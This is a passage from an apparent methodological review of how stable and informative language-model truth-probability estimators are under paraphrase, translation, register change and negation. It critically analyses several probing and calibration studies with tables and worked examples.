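A model's original accuracy can fall above the middle half of the random versions even if the model lost little accuracy. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, so the standard deviation across random versions can be at most 0.4 percentage points, and the middle half extends no more than about 0.3 points on either side of the centre. A slightly larger loss would put the original accuracy above that range. However, the random versions also contain some original wordings. If all six wordings were equally likely, the measured shift would be one-sixth smaller than the shift for paraphrases alone.

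### Comparing estimators and judging single statements

A stable AUPRC across paraphrase sets makes a comparison between estimators more trustworthy, provided the test set is large and the gap between estimators exceeds the spread across sets. In the same study of 34 models, rewording lowered overall accuracy by similar enough amounts that the models kept almost the same order, whether ranked by original accuracy or by median accuracy on the reworded versions. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was above .9 on every benchmark.

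But the set-to-set spread covers only the uncertainty due to wording. Wang criticizes researchers who rerun a test on the same questions and treat the variation as the whole margin of error. In his example, two models answer 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and never change their answers. Repeating the test would show no variation, but each model's number of correct answers would have a standard deviation of about five across different sets of 100 questions. The two-question lead is therefore weak evidence that one model is better.

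For T-REx, the uncertainty from the choice of facts is too small to put the probe's lead in doubt. It matters more for P(I know), where a gap of 2 or 3 points could easily disappear with new questions. *Resolving power* (2023) recommends using AUROC to choose between models in most such situations, even when AUPRC is the measure that matters, because AUROC generally distinguishes them better. AUPRC's disadvantage is modest for good models when positive items are reasonably common, as on T-REx.

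This averaging doesn't help a user who wants to know whether a particular statement is true. In the invented test set with an AUPRC of .93, a user who submits one random wording of a true statement has a 14% chance of getting a score of 0. The chance is zero for a stable fact and 50% for an unstable one. The AUPRC varies by only a fraction of a point across the paraphrase sets, and it doesn't show which kind of fact the user has submitted. To find out, the user would have to reword the statement and compare its scores.

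## Is the model's knowledge unstable, or only the method that reads it?

Both are probably unstable, but nobody appears to have measured how much each contributes to the changes in probability when the rewordings are ordinary paraphrases. A new probe trained on reworded statements often recovers part of the accuracy that the old probe lost, so some of the loss comes from the probe. Some of the loss usually remains, which suggests that the model's knowledge is unstable or that the rewordings are flawed.

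### From unstable scores to unstable knowledge

Mahaut and colleagues conclude that the models themselves depend too much on how a claim is worded, because the probe's scores for many facts varied widely with the wording. They start from a hypothesis by Petroni and colleagues (2019) that a language model may store a fact independently of the sentences it learned the fact from, rather than memorizing particular sentences.

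Concluding from a changed score that the model's knowledge is unstable assumes that the probe reads both wordings well and that they mean the same thing. A probe's score depends on the weights it learned in training as well as on the model's hidden state, so the score may change because the probe reads one wording badly, even if the model doesn't store the fact in a wording-dependent way.

Mahaut and colleagues call their methods robust because AUPRC is stable, but this doesn't rule out a bad probe. AUPRC would also be stable if the probe made unrelated errors on thousands of individual statements, because those errors would average out.

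Here is how a probe could cause the whole spread by itself. Suppose a hidden state consisted of only two numbers. The first, t, is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, whatever the wording. The second, w, describes the wording and is 0 for every sentence built from a template. A probe trained only on template sentences might end up with this formula, where σ is the sigmoid function that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1:

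$$\text{score} = \sigma(3t + 4w)$$

The weight of 4 on w doesn't affect scores in training, because w is always 0 there. True statements score .95 and false ones .05. If a paraphrase changes w but not t, the model's own representation of truth, the score still changes. A true statement's score falls to .27 when w = −1, and a false statement's score rises to .73 when w = 1.

Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, so a probe has many chances to pick up irrelevant features of this kind. Mahaut and colleagues trained their probe only on template sentences, so it could not learn from the training data to ignore changes of wording.

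Sequence probability measures the wording itself, as Mahaut and colleagues acknowledge, so it should change when a statement is reworded even if the model's knowledge is stable. That effect can't explain their result for single facts, which covers only the trained probe. But if someone repeated the analysis with sequence probability, the spread across rewordings would not be evidence about the model's knowledge.

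### Keep the probe or retrain it

Researchers can separate some of these explanations by testing the original, unchanged probe and a new probe on the reworded statements. They train the new probe on reworded statements about other facts.

| Original probe on new wording | Retrained probe on new wording | Likely source of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | No loss to explain |
| Inaccurate | Accurate | The original probe |
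| Inaccurate | Inaccurate | The model's hidden states, or statements damaged by the rewording |

In the two-number example, a probe trained on paraphrases with many values of w would learn to ignore w, and its scores would no longer change with rewording. If rewording instead pushed t to 0 for both true and false statements, retraining the probe would not help.

Even if a retrained probe succeeds, the model might represent truth in the same way in every wording, as in the example, or in a different way for each. A third probe, trained on all the wordings together, helps to tell these cases apart. If it does about as well as the specialized probes, the wordings share a usable signal.

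Researchers usually score all three probes by AUPRC or AUROC, which summarize performance over the whole test set. To explain the spread in probabilities across rewordings of the same fact, they have to recalculate that spread with each probe.

### English probes on French and Polish statements

Mahaut and colleagues tested their English-trained probes on translated statements without retraining. Depending on the model, the AUPRC was between .87 and .96 on the English originals, between .73 and .91 on the French translations, and between .61 and .91 on the Polish ones, against a baseline of .5. Scores fell least for the models with at least 40 billion parameters and the instruction-tuned Mistral model.

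Researchers infer from a probe's results that language models encode confidence in facts similarly across languages. This fits poorly with the idea that knowledge is tied to particular wordings, since a translation changes nearly every word. Some facts could still be tied to their wording while others are not. The probe may also benefit from names, which often stay the same in translation. "Victor Hugo" and "France" are spelled the same in French, and the false statements differ from the true ones only in the object.

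The rank correlations between languages show how much of this agreement extends to single facts.

| Model | English and French | English and Polish |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-40B | .90 | .86 |
| Falcon-40B-Instruct | .92 | .87 |
| Mixtral | .87 | .77 |
| Falcon-7B | .79 | .44 |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | .67 | .35 |
| Mistral-7B | .67 | .58 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | .65 | .53 |

A correlation of .65 may not show any agreement about single facts. Suppose a probe ranks every true statement above every false one in both languages, but the order within each half is random. With equal numbers of true and false statements, the rank correlation is still .75, because the two halves stay in the same places. If Mahaut and colleagues calculated the correlations over true and false statements together, only values above .75 require the probe to be consistent about which true statements it ranks as most certain.

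By that standard, the three largest models show real agreement in both languages. Mistral-7B-Instruct's values could come entirely from separating true from false, which would also explain why its probe transferred well by AUPRC even though its correlations were among the lowest.

### A fall to near chance that may not come from rewording

In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (May 2026), a fixed probe's AUROC fell from above .999 to between .52 and .59 on 106 paraphrased questions. The paper attributes the fall to the probe's dependence on surface wording, but the experiment can't establish this.

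The researcher made two copies of each of five models, then trained one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong answers. The probe had to tell the hidden states of the two copies apart, not tell true statements from false ones.

The paper also gives no AUROC for the same 106 questions in their original wording, so we can't tell how much accuracy the probe would have lost on them without the rewording. New questions alone seem unlikely to have caused the loss, because the main probes still scored above .99 on exam questions from MMLU for four of the five models. Those questions differ from the training questions in wording as well as topic, so if a change of wording were enough to make the probe fail, it should have failed on MMLU too.

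According to the paper's limitations section, the paraphrase test may also have used copies trained with different settings from those in the other experiment, because the original computing environment was lost. Probes can detect traces of training that have nothing to do with honesty. In a control experiment, the researcher trained two copies on random data, and a probe could still tell them apart with an AUROC of about .99 to 1. A probe that relies on traces of one training run could therefore fail on differently trained copies even if the questions weren't reworded.

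The researcher found little overlap between these traces and the direction that separated the honest and dishonest copies. But the traces came from a different pair of copies, so the honest and dishonest pair may have had traces of its own.

Scores also fell by almost the same amount for all three kinds of paraphrase, although swapping synonyms changes a question less than back-translation does. A probe that depends on wording should lose less accuracy from the smaller change. The similar losses suggest a cause common to all three tests, although scores this close to chance leave little room for differences to appear. Scoring the original 106 questions with the same copies would show whether rewording had any effect.

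### Medical questions in four styles

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (September 2026) make a clearer comparison in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a set based on the US medical licensing exam, and paired each question once with its correct answer and once with a wrong one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rewrote every pair in four styles, or registers: a textbook, a patient, a clinical note and a casual internet post.

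The styles differ from each other much more than typical paraphrases do. The clinical note version of a question about right-sided heart failure is "Most common etiology R-sided HF?", and the casual version begins with "ok so" and ends with "lol".

Mishra and colleagues tested four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They trained linear probes on 400 of the facts and tested them on the other 100, which were the same for every style. The table shows AUROC averaged over the four models.

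| Style of the test questions | Probe trained on textbook style | Probe trained on all four styles | Probe trained on the same style as the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | .780 | .763 | .780 |
| Patient | .728 | .767 | .790 |
| Casual | .696 | .725 | .730 |
| Clinical note | .631 | .663 | .684 |

The textbook probe lost .095 on average when the style changed, and retraining recovered about half of that. For the patient style, retraining recovered the whole loss, so the models' hidden states separated correct from incorrect answers as well as before, and the loss came entirely from the probe. For the clinical notes, retraining recovered about a third.

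The probe trained on all four styles did nearly as well as the specialized ones. This suggests that the models use largely the same signal for correctness in each style, and that the textbook probe had mixed that signal with features of textbook prose.

The loss from leaving a probe unchanged is larger than .095. Mishra and colleagues chose the best layer separately for each model and style, using the test questions, so even their fixed probe was slightly adapted to the new style. When they chose the layer using only textbook questions, the average loss rose to .160. A new probe at a newly chosen layer recovers about 70% of that loss.

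With 100 test facts, the 95% interval for a single model's AUROC extends about .06 in each direction, which is as large as the gains from retraining. The gains appear in all three new styles and are averaged over four models, but the four results aren't independent because the models answered the same questions.

Surrogate token probability uses no training sentences, so it can't pick up irrelevant features from them, but it still lost about .063 when the style changed. The probe's training therefore doesn't explain all of the loss.

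### Did the new style change the meaning?

The rewriting itself could explain part of the remaining loss. The textbook version of the heart failure question is about the most frequent cause, while the casual version is about what "actually causes" the condition. A less common cause would be a wrong answer to the textbook version but a reasonable answer to the casual one.

Mishra and colleagues found that the generator also tended to silently replace wrong medical answers with right ones unless the prompt included an example of how to preserve an error. The corrected answer is still labeled "wrong", so a probe loses accuracy when it classifies the answer as right.

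The researchers used two other language models to grade the rewritten wrong answers, then removed the facts whose rewritten versions received low marks. This changed the average loss by at most 0.0023. GPT-5 Nano flagged 40% of the wrong-answer versions and Grok 4.3 flagged one in 300, but the result was almost the same with either model. Badly rewritten wrong answers therefore don't seem to explain much of the average loss. The filter may have missed changes to the question, such as the missing "most frequent".

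### What else a probe learns from its training data

The same probes lost more accuracy on questions from another exam than on questions in another style. On MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance exam questions, their average AUROC was only .561.

Mishra and colleagues then had Claude rewrite 100 of these questions to look like those in MedQA, leaving the answers unchanged. The AUROC was .559, so the style of the questions wasn't the problem. When Claude rewrote the answers as well, the AUROC rose to .727.

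The probes were trained on text that Claude had rewritten, so they may have partly learned how Claude phrases correct and incorrect answers. Alternatively, rewriting may have made the wrong answers easier to recognize. In either case, the facts were the same but accuracy depended heavily on the wording of the answers, as one would expect if the probes had learned features of their training sentences.

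A probe trained on MedMCQA worked well on new MedMCQA questions, with an average AUROC of .766. But Claude had also rewritten those questions and answers, so the result doesn't show how well a retrained probe would do on the exam's original text.

### Retraining on damaged and unusual sentences

Haller and colleagues argue that testing an old probe on new sentences shows how well the probe generalizes, but not how well the model's knowledge does. They therefore trained and tested new probes on each altered version of a dataset, and treated poor results as evidence that the model's own representation of truth had weakened.

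They tested ten models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families on four datasets, including Azaria and Mitchell's set of true and false statements. They altered the statements with typos, stray punctuation, negation, translation into French and Spanish, and the inverted word order of the Star Wars character Yoda ("Much to learn, you still have"). The typos ranged from one changed character per statement to five.

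Haller and colleagues compared these alterations on a common scale by measuring how unfamiliar each one made the text to the model. They used perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. To calculate it, they take the average log-probability used for sequence probability, negate it and exponentiate the result. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

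Perplexity is only an indirect measure of how well the training data covered a kind of sentence. Haller and colleagues checked this measure with an OLMo model, whose training data are public. Versions of the dataset with higher perplexity tended to share fewer six-token sequences with the training data (correlation −.69).

They then plotted the AUROC of each altered dataset against its average perplexity and fitted a straight line. A steeper downward slope means that accuracy falls faster as the wording becomes less familiar. The table shows the slopes for Azaria and Mitchell's statements.

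| Model | Non-linear probe | Linear probe | Surrogate token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −.45 | −.49 | −.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −.43 | −.46 | −.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −.98 | −.37 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −.07 | .00 | −.08 |

For Llama 3.1 8B, all three methods had an AUROC of at least .96 on the original statements, and all three lost accuracy as perplexity rose. (The paper's main text gives the two probes' slopes the other way round, −.43 for the linear probe and −.46 for the non-linear one, but the difference is too small to matter.) The probes were retrained for each alteration, so unfamiliarity with the new sentences can't explain their loss of accuracy.

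The size of these losses is unclear. Haller and colleagues call the slopes standardized, but one of them is −5.30, and a fully standardized slope with a single predictor equals the correlation, which can't be lower than −1. They must have scaled the numbers differently, and without knowing how, a reader can't convert a slope into lost points of AUROC.

### Are larger models less stable?

Haller and colleagues found the steepest slopes in their largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, and suggest that increasing a model's size may make its representation of truth less robust. With surrogate token probability, however, the slope was flatter for the 70B model than for the smaller Llama models in the table.

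When the wording became unusual, the 70B model's answers to a direct question about truth held up better than the probes on all four datasets. If the model's knowledge had collapsed, those answers should have become unreliable too. The information evidently still reached the model's output, so the probes probably failed to detect it.

The choice of layers may be one reason. Haller and colleagues tested layers 16, 20, 24 and 28, plus the eighth-from-last and last layers. These cover the second half of the 32-layer 8B model fairly well, but in the 80-layer 70B model they leave out everything between layer 28 and the last eight. Haller and colleagues also chose the best layer using the original statements and kept it for the altered ones. If the signal was clearer at another layer after the alteration, the retrained probe could not have detected it there.

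The flat slopes for the Gemma models need a similar check. Seven of the eight linear-probe slopes are zero to two decimal places, with standard errors of zero. A probe that performed at chance on every version of a dataset would produce this result. Haller and colleagues left a small Llama model out of their size comparison because its AUROC began at only .59 and had little room to fall toward chance.

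### Two slopes for the same benchmark

The paper gives two very different slopes for Llama 3.1 8B with the non-linear probe on MMLU. One is −1.76, the model's steepest slope across the four datasets. The other is −0.53, from an experiment on what the paper calls the full dataset.

The difference between the overall slopes probably comes from the choice of topics, though the paper doesn't say whether it does. The first slope comes from a subset of 11 topics, while a later analysis covers all 57. The slopes for single topics only partly support this explanation. They average −1.06 for the 11 topics and −.79 for all 57. The subset is unusually sensitive because it includes three of the four steepest topics, all of them high school history courses whose questions run to more than 200 words. But the averages differ by only about a third, which doesn't obviously explain a threefold difference.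 The claim that MMLU is especially fragile is unreliable until someone recalculates the overall slopes.

In the experiment that produced the −.53, Haller and colleagues tested whether representations are more robust when the model knows the answer. They kept only the questions that Llama had answered correctly and found a slope of −.67, slightly steeper than for all the questions. They conclude that a correct answer doesn't imply a robust representation. But they checked Llama's answers only on the original questions. If Llama still answered the altered questions correctly while the probe failed, the problem would be in the probe.

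### Negation

Fixed and retrained probes differ most on negated statements. In earlier experiments, Herrmann and Levinstein found that a probing method failed once they added negated sentences. Haller and colleagues retrained their probes on negated statements and found no loss of AUROC. They conclude that the earlier failure came from the trained probe, not from the model's representations.

Retraining the probe on negated statements may be too lenient a test. A probe trained only on negated statements could classify "Paris is not in France" by detecting that "Paris is in France" is true and reversing the answer. It would get every statement right even if the model had no representation of whether the negated sentence was true. A probe trained on ordinary and negated statements together couldn't use this shortcut unless it also detected the negation. Mishra and colleagues cite Bürger and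 colleagues (2024), who found a representation with one direction for truth and a separate one for whether a sentence is negated.

Surrogate token probability was less accurate on negated statements, although their perplexity was no higher. So the model had some difficulty with negation when it judged the sentences itself, even though a probe could separate their hidden states.

### Translation and unfamiliar wording

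Translation doesn't fit the explanation that unfamiliar wording makes the probe worse at separating true statements from false ones. In Haller and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B, translated statements had about the same perplexity as the English originals, meaning their wording was about as predictable to the model, but the retrained probe's AUROC fell more than the change in perplexity would predict.

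This is consistent with the transfer that Mahaut and colleagues found. Their English probes kept much of their accuracy on French but lost some, and a retrained probe can also lose some. The two studies used different models, statements and metrics, so their losses can't be compared directly. Machine translation errors may explain part of the loss in either study.

Topics don't follow the expected pattern either. US history questions were among the most predictable for the model and had one of the steepest slopes, while electrical engineering questions had high perplexity and a slope of only −.20. The slopes differ partly because the probe's AUROC on electrical engineering was only .64 before any alteration, so it had less room to fall than on US history, where it was .81.

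The study's main limitation as evidence about paraphrases is the kind of rewording it uses. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that their alterations are artificial and that less common natural phrasings would be a more realistic test. They didn't run that test because it is hard to automatically generate paraphrases that are unusual enough and still keep the meaning. Mishra and colleagues nevertheless cite this study and the one by Levinstein and Herrmann as showing that probes fail under paraphrasing and negation.

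A typo can also destroy information that a statement needs. Changing one letter can turn one chemical symbol into another, and five changes in a short sentence can make a name unrecognizable. We can't expect any reader to judge such a statement as reliably as the original. Mixtral's paraphrases, by contrast, can make a statement more natural, as "Michie Mee is a professional actress" does with the template sentence it replaces. We may therefore learn little from garbled text about the spread that Mahaut and colleagues found.

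### How much of each explanation is left

There is strong evidence that probes learn features of their training sentences. Retraining removed the whole loss for patient-style questions and about half of the average loss across styles, and rewriting the answers raised a fixed probe's AUROC from .561 to .727. Mahaut and colleagues used a fixed probe trained on template sentences, so some of the spread they found across wordings of the same fact very likely comes from the probe.

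Paraphrases that change a statement's meaning probably explain less of the average loss, since filtering hardly affected the medical results. They could still explain many of the most extreme cases, because one such paraphrase is enough to give a fact a large spread.

Studies that don't use probes also suggest that the model's knowledge is unstable. Elazar and colleagues found that models often gave different answers to two wordings of the same fact, and Faghih and colleagues found the same with newer models. But a failure under one wording may show only that the model can't always retrieve the fact, not that it memorized a sentence.

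Mahaut and colleagues' data would allow a more direct test. A researcher could paraphrase the 27,000 true training statements and their false counterparts, train a new probe on the original and paraphrased statements together, and recalculate the within-fact spread on the test facts. Suppose the eight Louvre sentences had a spread of .24 with the old probe and .05 with the new one. If the new probe separated true from false statements at least as well, most of the original spread would have come from the old probe.

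Researchers could train several new probes from different random starting points to find out why some facts remain unstable. If different facts were unstable with each probe, the instability would still come mainly from the probes. If the same facts were unstable with every probe, the cause would be the model or the paraphrases, and people could read the paraphrases of those facts to see which had changed the meaning.

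## Can a truth probability be stable and still uninformative?

A truth probability can be stable and still uninformative. For example, an estimator that returns .5 for every statement has a within-fact spread of zero and the same AUPRC on every paraphrase set, but it tells the user nothing. Accuracy scores are enough to detect this extreme case, because they are no better than chance. They are worse for detecting an estimator that separates easy questions from hard ones but whose output hardly changes with the meaning of a particular answer.

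Checks of logical consistency can also miss a forecaster that gives every statement the same probability. Paleka and colleagues test forecasts against ten rules of probability, and a forecaster that always answers .5 would pass seven of them. For example, it gives two paraphrases equal probabilities, and its probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1. It would fail the rule that the probability of "A or B" equals the probability of A plus that of "B but not A", because .5 does not equal .5 + .5.

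Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had to deal with this problem when they trained a probe without labelled examples. They paired each question with both "Yes" and "No" and looked for a probe whose two probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻, add up to 1. Since .5 and .5 meet that condition, they added a penalty for low confidence. Training minimizes the average of

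$$(p^+ + p^- - 1)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

For .5 and .5, this comes to .25. For .9 and .1, it is only .01.

A probe can give confident answers that have nothing to do with truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves that a probe can reduce both terms to zero by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. For example, a probe could give "Yes" a probability of 1 for every question that mentions a city and 0 for all others, and do the opposite for "No". This probe would also be stable under paraphrasing, since a reworded question usually still mentions the city. A probability of .5 can also be a good answer, since *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) notes that it is a coherent belief about a coin flip. Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy as well as coherence, and a researcher can check accuracy only with labelled examples.

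### Robustness, stability and sensitivity

Xia and colleagues propose three measures for the confidence scores that estimators give to a model's answers. None of them requires knowing which answers are correct.

Robustness concerns reworded instructions. The researchers put the same question to a model under several instructions and keep those that lead to an answer with the same meaning. If Cᵢ is the set of confidence scores for question i, and N is the number of questions, then

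$$\text{robustness} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{SD}(C_i)$$

A robustness of .95 therefore means that the standard deviation for a question is .05 on average.

The researchers use the same formula to measure stability across reworded answers. They keep the instruction fixed, sample several answers to each question, and group them by meaning. They then calculate the standard deviation of the scores in the largest group.

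Sensitivity concerns answers with different meanings. Let Lᵢ be the scores in the largest group and Sᵢ those in the smallest, and let D(A, B) be the average absolute difference between a score from A and a score from B. Then

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left| D(L_i, S_i) - D(L_i, L_i) \right|$$

Sensitivity measures whether a score moves when the meaning changes, but not whether it moves in the right direction. In one example, Llama 3.3 70B had to name the type of lens that is thicker at the edges than in the middle. Its verbalized confidence was 0 for the correct answers "Concave" and "Concave lens" and 1 for the wrong answer "Convex". These confidences are exactly backwards, yet stability and sensitivity are both 1, the best possible value.

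### An estimator that sees only the question

Xia and colleagues first tried their measures on four artificial estimators, in a simulation with 100,000 questions and ten answers to each. Each question had its own chance of a correct answer, c, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The Brier score in the table is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), so lower is better.

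| Estimator | Brier score | AUROC | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones | .00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Returns c, whatever the answer | .17 | .83 | 1.00 | .00 |
| Returns 1 with probability c, otherwise 0 | .33 | .67 | .72 | .18 |
| Always returns .5 | .25 | .50 | 1.00 | .00 |

The estimator that returns c knows how hard the question is but nothing about the answer. Its AUROC is high because correct answers come mostly from easy questions and wrong answers mostly from hard ones. Among correct answers, c has a density of 2c, and among wrong answers, 2(1 − c). The chance that a random correct answer has a higher c than a random wrong one is

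$$\int_0^1 2c\,(2c - c^2)\,dc = \frac{4}{3} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{5}{6} \approx .83$$

A similar calculation also gives an AUPRC of 5/6, against a floor of .5. But the estimator gives all ten answers to a question the same score, so its scores can't help anyone choose between them.

According to *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025), a question's subject area and format help predict whether a model will answer it correctly. A method that predicts errors can therefore score well without detecting anything about the information the model has learned.

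The estimator that returns 1 or 0 at random has a sensitivity of .18, although its scores for the ten answers to a question are unrelated to their meaning. The formula takes an absolute value for each question, so chance differences in either direction raise the average. A low but positive sensitivity is therefore weak evidence that an estimator reacts to meaning, especially if its scores are also unstable.

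### Ten estimators on eleven models

Xia and colleagues then tested ten estimators on eleven models, including versions of Mistral, Llama, Qwen and OLMo, as well as GPT-4o. They could use only five of the estimators on GPT-4o. They used 1,000 test questions from each of four datasets. To test robustness, they wrote ten instructions, such as "Answer the question with minimal words", and left the question unchanged. To test stability and sensitivity, they sampled ten answers to each question.

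The table shows results averaged over the models. Each cell gives the value for SciQ, a set of science questions, followed by the value for PopQA. The average standard deviation is 1 minus the robustness.

| Estimator | Robustness | Average standard deviation | Sensitivity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate token probability | .95 / .93 | .05 / .07 | .18 / .25 | .73 / .80 |
| Trained probe on the answer (SAPLMA) | .89 / .92 | .11 / .08 | .21 / .10 | .75 / .88 |
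| Sequence probability of the answer | .94 / .95 | .06 / .05 | .17 / .20 | .68 / .84 |
| Sequence probability, rescaled | .99 / .99 | .01 / .01 | .04 / .04 | .68 / .84 |
| Verbalized confidence | .99 / .98 | .01 / .02 | .03 / .07 | .64 / .66 |
| Trained probe on the question, for P(I know) | .98 / .97 | .02 / .03 | .00 / .00 | .68 / .82 |

The other four estimators had a robustness of at least .98 and a sensitivity of at most .07 on both datasets. Anyone who looked only at robustness would prefer verbalized confidence to the SAPLMA probe, although the probe was much better at separating correct answers from wrong ones.

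The two rows for sequence probability show how misleading the comparison can be. The rescaled version uses Platt scaling, which multiplies the score by one fitted number, adds another and applies a sigmoid function. This barely affects the order of the scores, so the AUROC is the same. But it narrows their range, which cut the average standard deviation on SciQ from .06 to .01 and the sensitivity from .17 to .04. The rescaled estimator looks more robust but contains no new information. Rescaling would shrink a within-fact spread in the same way.

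The probe for P(I know) uses the hidden state at the last token of the question. A language model computes each token's hidden state only from that token and those before it, so the probe's output is the same whatever answer follows. This guarantees its stability of 1.00 and sensitivity of .00. This insensitivity to the answer is acceptable for estimating whether the model will answer correctly, but it makes the probe useless for choosing between two answers.

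The SAPLMA probe uses the last token of the answer instead, so its score can depend on the answer's meaning but also on trivial changes to the ending. In the lens example, it gave "Concave" a score of 1.00 and "Concave lens" a score of .07. The wrong answer, "Convex", also got 1.00.

A further analysis by Xia and colleagues supports the idea that some estimators react to correctness. The sensitivity of surrogate token probability was .23 when the two groups of answers were both correct or both wrong, and .35 when only one group was correct. For the SAPLMA probe, sensitivity rose from .17 to .27, while for verbalized confidence it hardly changed.

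### Does stability go with accuracy?

Across models and estimators, robustness and stability were weakly and negatively correlated with accuracy metrics. Kendall's τ with AUROC was −.33 for robustness and −.25 for stability, so estimators whose scores moved less tended to be slightly worse at separating correct from wrong answers. Sensitivity was positively correlated with AUROC (τ = .26) and strongly negatively correlated with stability (τ = −.80). Much of this pattern would arise if some estimators used a narrower range of scores than others.

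Larger models did slightly better on the three measures overall, but the trend varied with the estimator and the model family. For verbalized confidence, robustness and stability generally improved with size, while sensitivity showed no consistent trend.

Paleka and colleagues found a more encouraging relation for forecasts. Forecasters that violated the probability rules less tended to have better Brier scores. The correlation was above .9 for some rules about conditional probabilities, but there was little relation for other rules. The researchers excluded forecasters with a Brier score worse than .25, the score from always answering .5. They also built a forecaster that adjusts its answers to related questions until the answers are consistent with each other. It became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but not on other rules, and its forecasts didn't become more accurate.

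### Limits of the three measures

Xia and colleagues didn't paraphrase the questions, so their robustness results can't be compared directly with the within-fact spread that Mahaut and colleagues found for reworded statements. Stability is a closer match because it covers different wordings of the same answer. But short answers leave little room for rewording, and two identical answers to the same question usually get the same score.

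The stability figures are also uncertain. For sequence probability on SciQ, the overall value is .92, but an appendix lists .97 for instruction-tuned models and .94 for reasoning models. If those two groups contain all the models, the overall average can't be lower than both group averages.

The robustness measure excludes every instruction that changed the meaning of the answer, so the results apply only to cases in which that meaning stayed the same. This removed an average of 36% of the instructions on PopQA and 12% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

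The test of verbalized confidence also reworded the wrong instruction, changing the request for the answer instead of the request for the confidence. When Xia and colleagues reworded the request for confidence, average robustness fell from .986 to .913, and the average standard deviation rose about sixfold, from .014 to .087. Some of the new requests asked for phrases such as "Highly Likely", which the researchers converted to numbers, so part of the increase may come from the conversion.

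GPT-4o grouped answers by meaning and labeled each one correct or incorrect. Two people checked 200 examples. When they agreed on whether an answer was correct, GPT-4o's label matched theirs 94.6% of the time, and each of them approved at least 96% of its groupings, so its mistakes are probably too rare to explain the main results.

A high average can also hide extreme cases. Qwen2.5 14B gave equivalent answers to a question about the anode under all ten instructions, but its surrogate token probability was 1 under five of them and 0 under the other five. The standard deviation for that question is .5, the highest possible. If 10% of questions had this standard deviation and the probabilities for the rest didn't change, robustness would be .95, the same as this estimator's value on SciQ.

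### Models that are consistently wrong

A score can also be stable because the model makes the same mistake every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for questions on which a model's most probable answer was wrong and 15 further samples all had the same meaning. On SciQ, larger models made about as many of these errors as smaller ones, or slightly more, but far fewer errors that varied between samples.

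They then measured how well different estimators separate each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ.

| Estimator | Errors that vary between samples | Errors repeated in every sample |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability of the answer | .82 | .63 |
| Surrogate token probability | .76 | .63 |
| Trained probe | .92 | .79 |
| Agreement between sampled answers | .88 | .46 |

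Agreement between samples fell below chance because samples agree on repeated errors as much as they do on correct answers. The trained probe held up best but also lost accuracy. Different models seldom shared these errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B repeated one. Tan and colleagues therefore combined the probe with one trained on a second model's hidden states, which raised the AUROC on repeated errors from .79 to .87.

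They sampled answers to a fixed wording, so a paraphrase might still have exposed some of the errors. A repeated error also doesn't prove that the model has stored a falsehood. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tests questions with a retrieved passage. It attributes a repeated error to distraction by the passage only if the model strongly favours the correct answer without it.

### A control in which the meaning changes

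A paraphrase test needs a second set of statements that look similar but should get different probabilities. The simplest control swaps the object and keeps the rest of the wording. The scores below are invented, except for estimator A's scores for Paris, which come from the earlier Louvre example.

| Wording | A: Paris | A: Rome | B: Paris | B: Rome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Louvre is located in … | .98 | .12 | .52 | .51 |
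| … is home to the Louvre. | .90 | .10 | .51 | .52 |
| It is in … that the Louvre stands. | .24 | .03 | .50 | .50 |

Estimator B does much better than A on the paraphrase test, with a within-fact spread of .01 for Paris against A's .33. But A scores Paris .62 higher than Rome on average, while B scores the two cities the same. The awkward third wording lowers A's scores for both cities, but Paris remains well ahead. The average gap should be calculated as Paris minus Rome, not as an absolute value, so that an estimator that scores Rome higher doesn't pass.

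Rescaling the scores can shrink the gap, as it did with Platt scaling. A researcher can avoid this problem by also calculating the AUROC over the wordings of each fact. The AUROC is 1 for A, because every Paris score is higher than every Rome score, and 0.5 for B.

Mahaut and colleagues already had a false version of each fact with the object swapped, so they could have compared the gap in probability between the true and false versions with the spread in probability across paraphrases.

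Swapping the object isn't a perfect control. "Louvre" and "Paris" often occur together in text, so an estimator that only measured how strongly the names are associated would pass this test. Adding a negation exposes such an estimator, because "The Louvre is not in Paris" contains the same names but is false.

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, show how badly a model can handle negation. They gave models short texts to classify under one of three labels, then asked in separate questions whether a label applied and whether it did not. For each of 480 pairs, they measured how far the two probabilities were from adding up to 1. The average gap was .293 for Qwen3.8-27B's surrogate token probability, .122 for its verbalized confidence, and .064 for Jev, a commercial model built to return probabilities instead of text.

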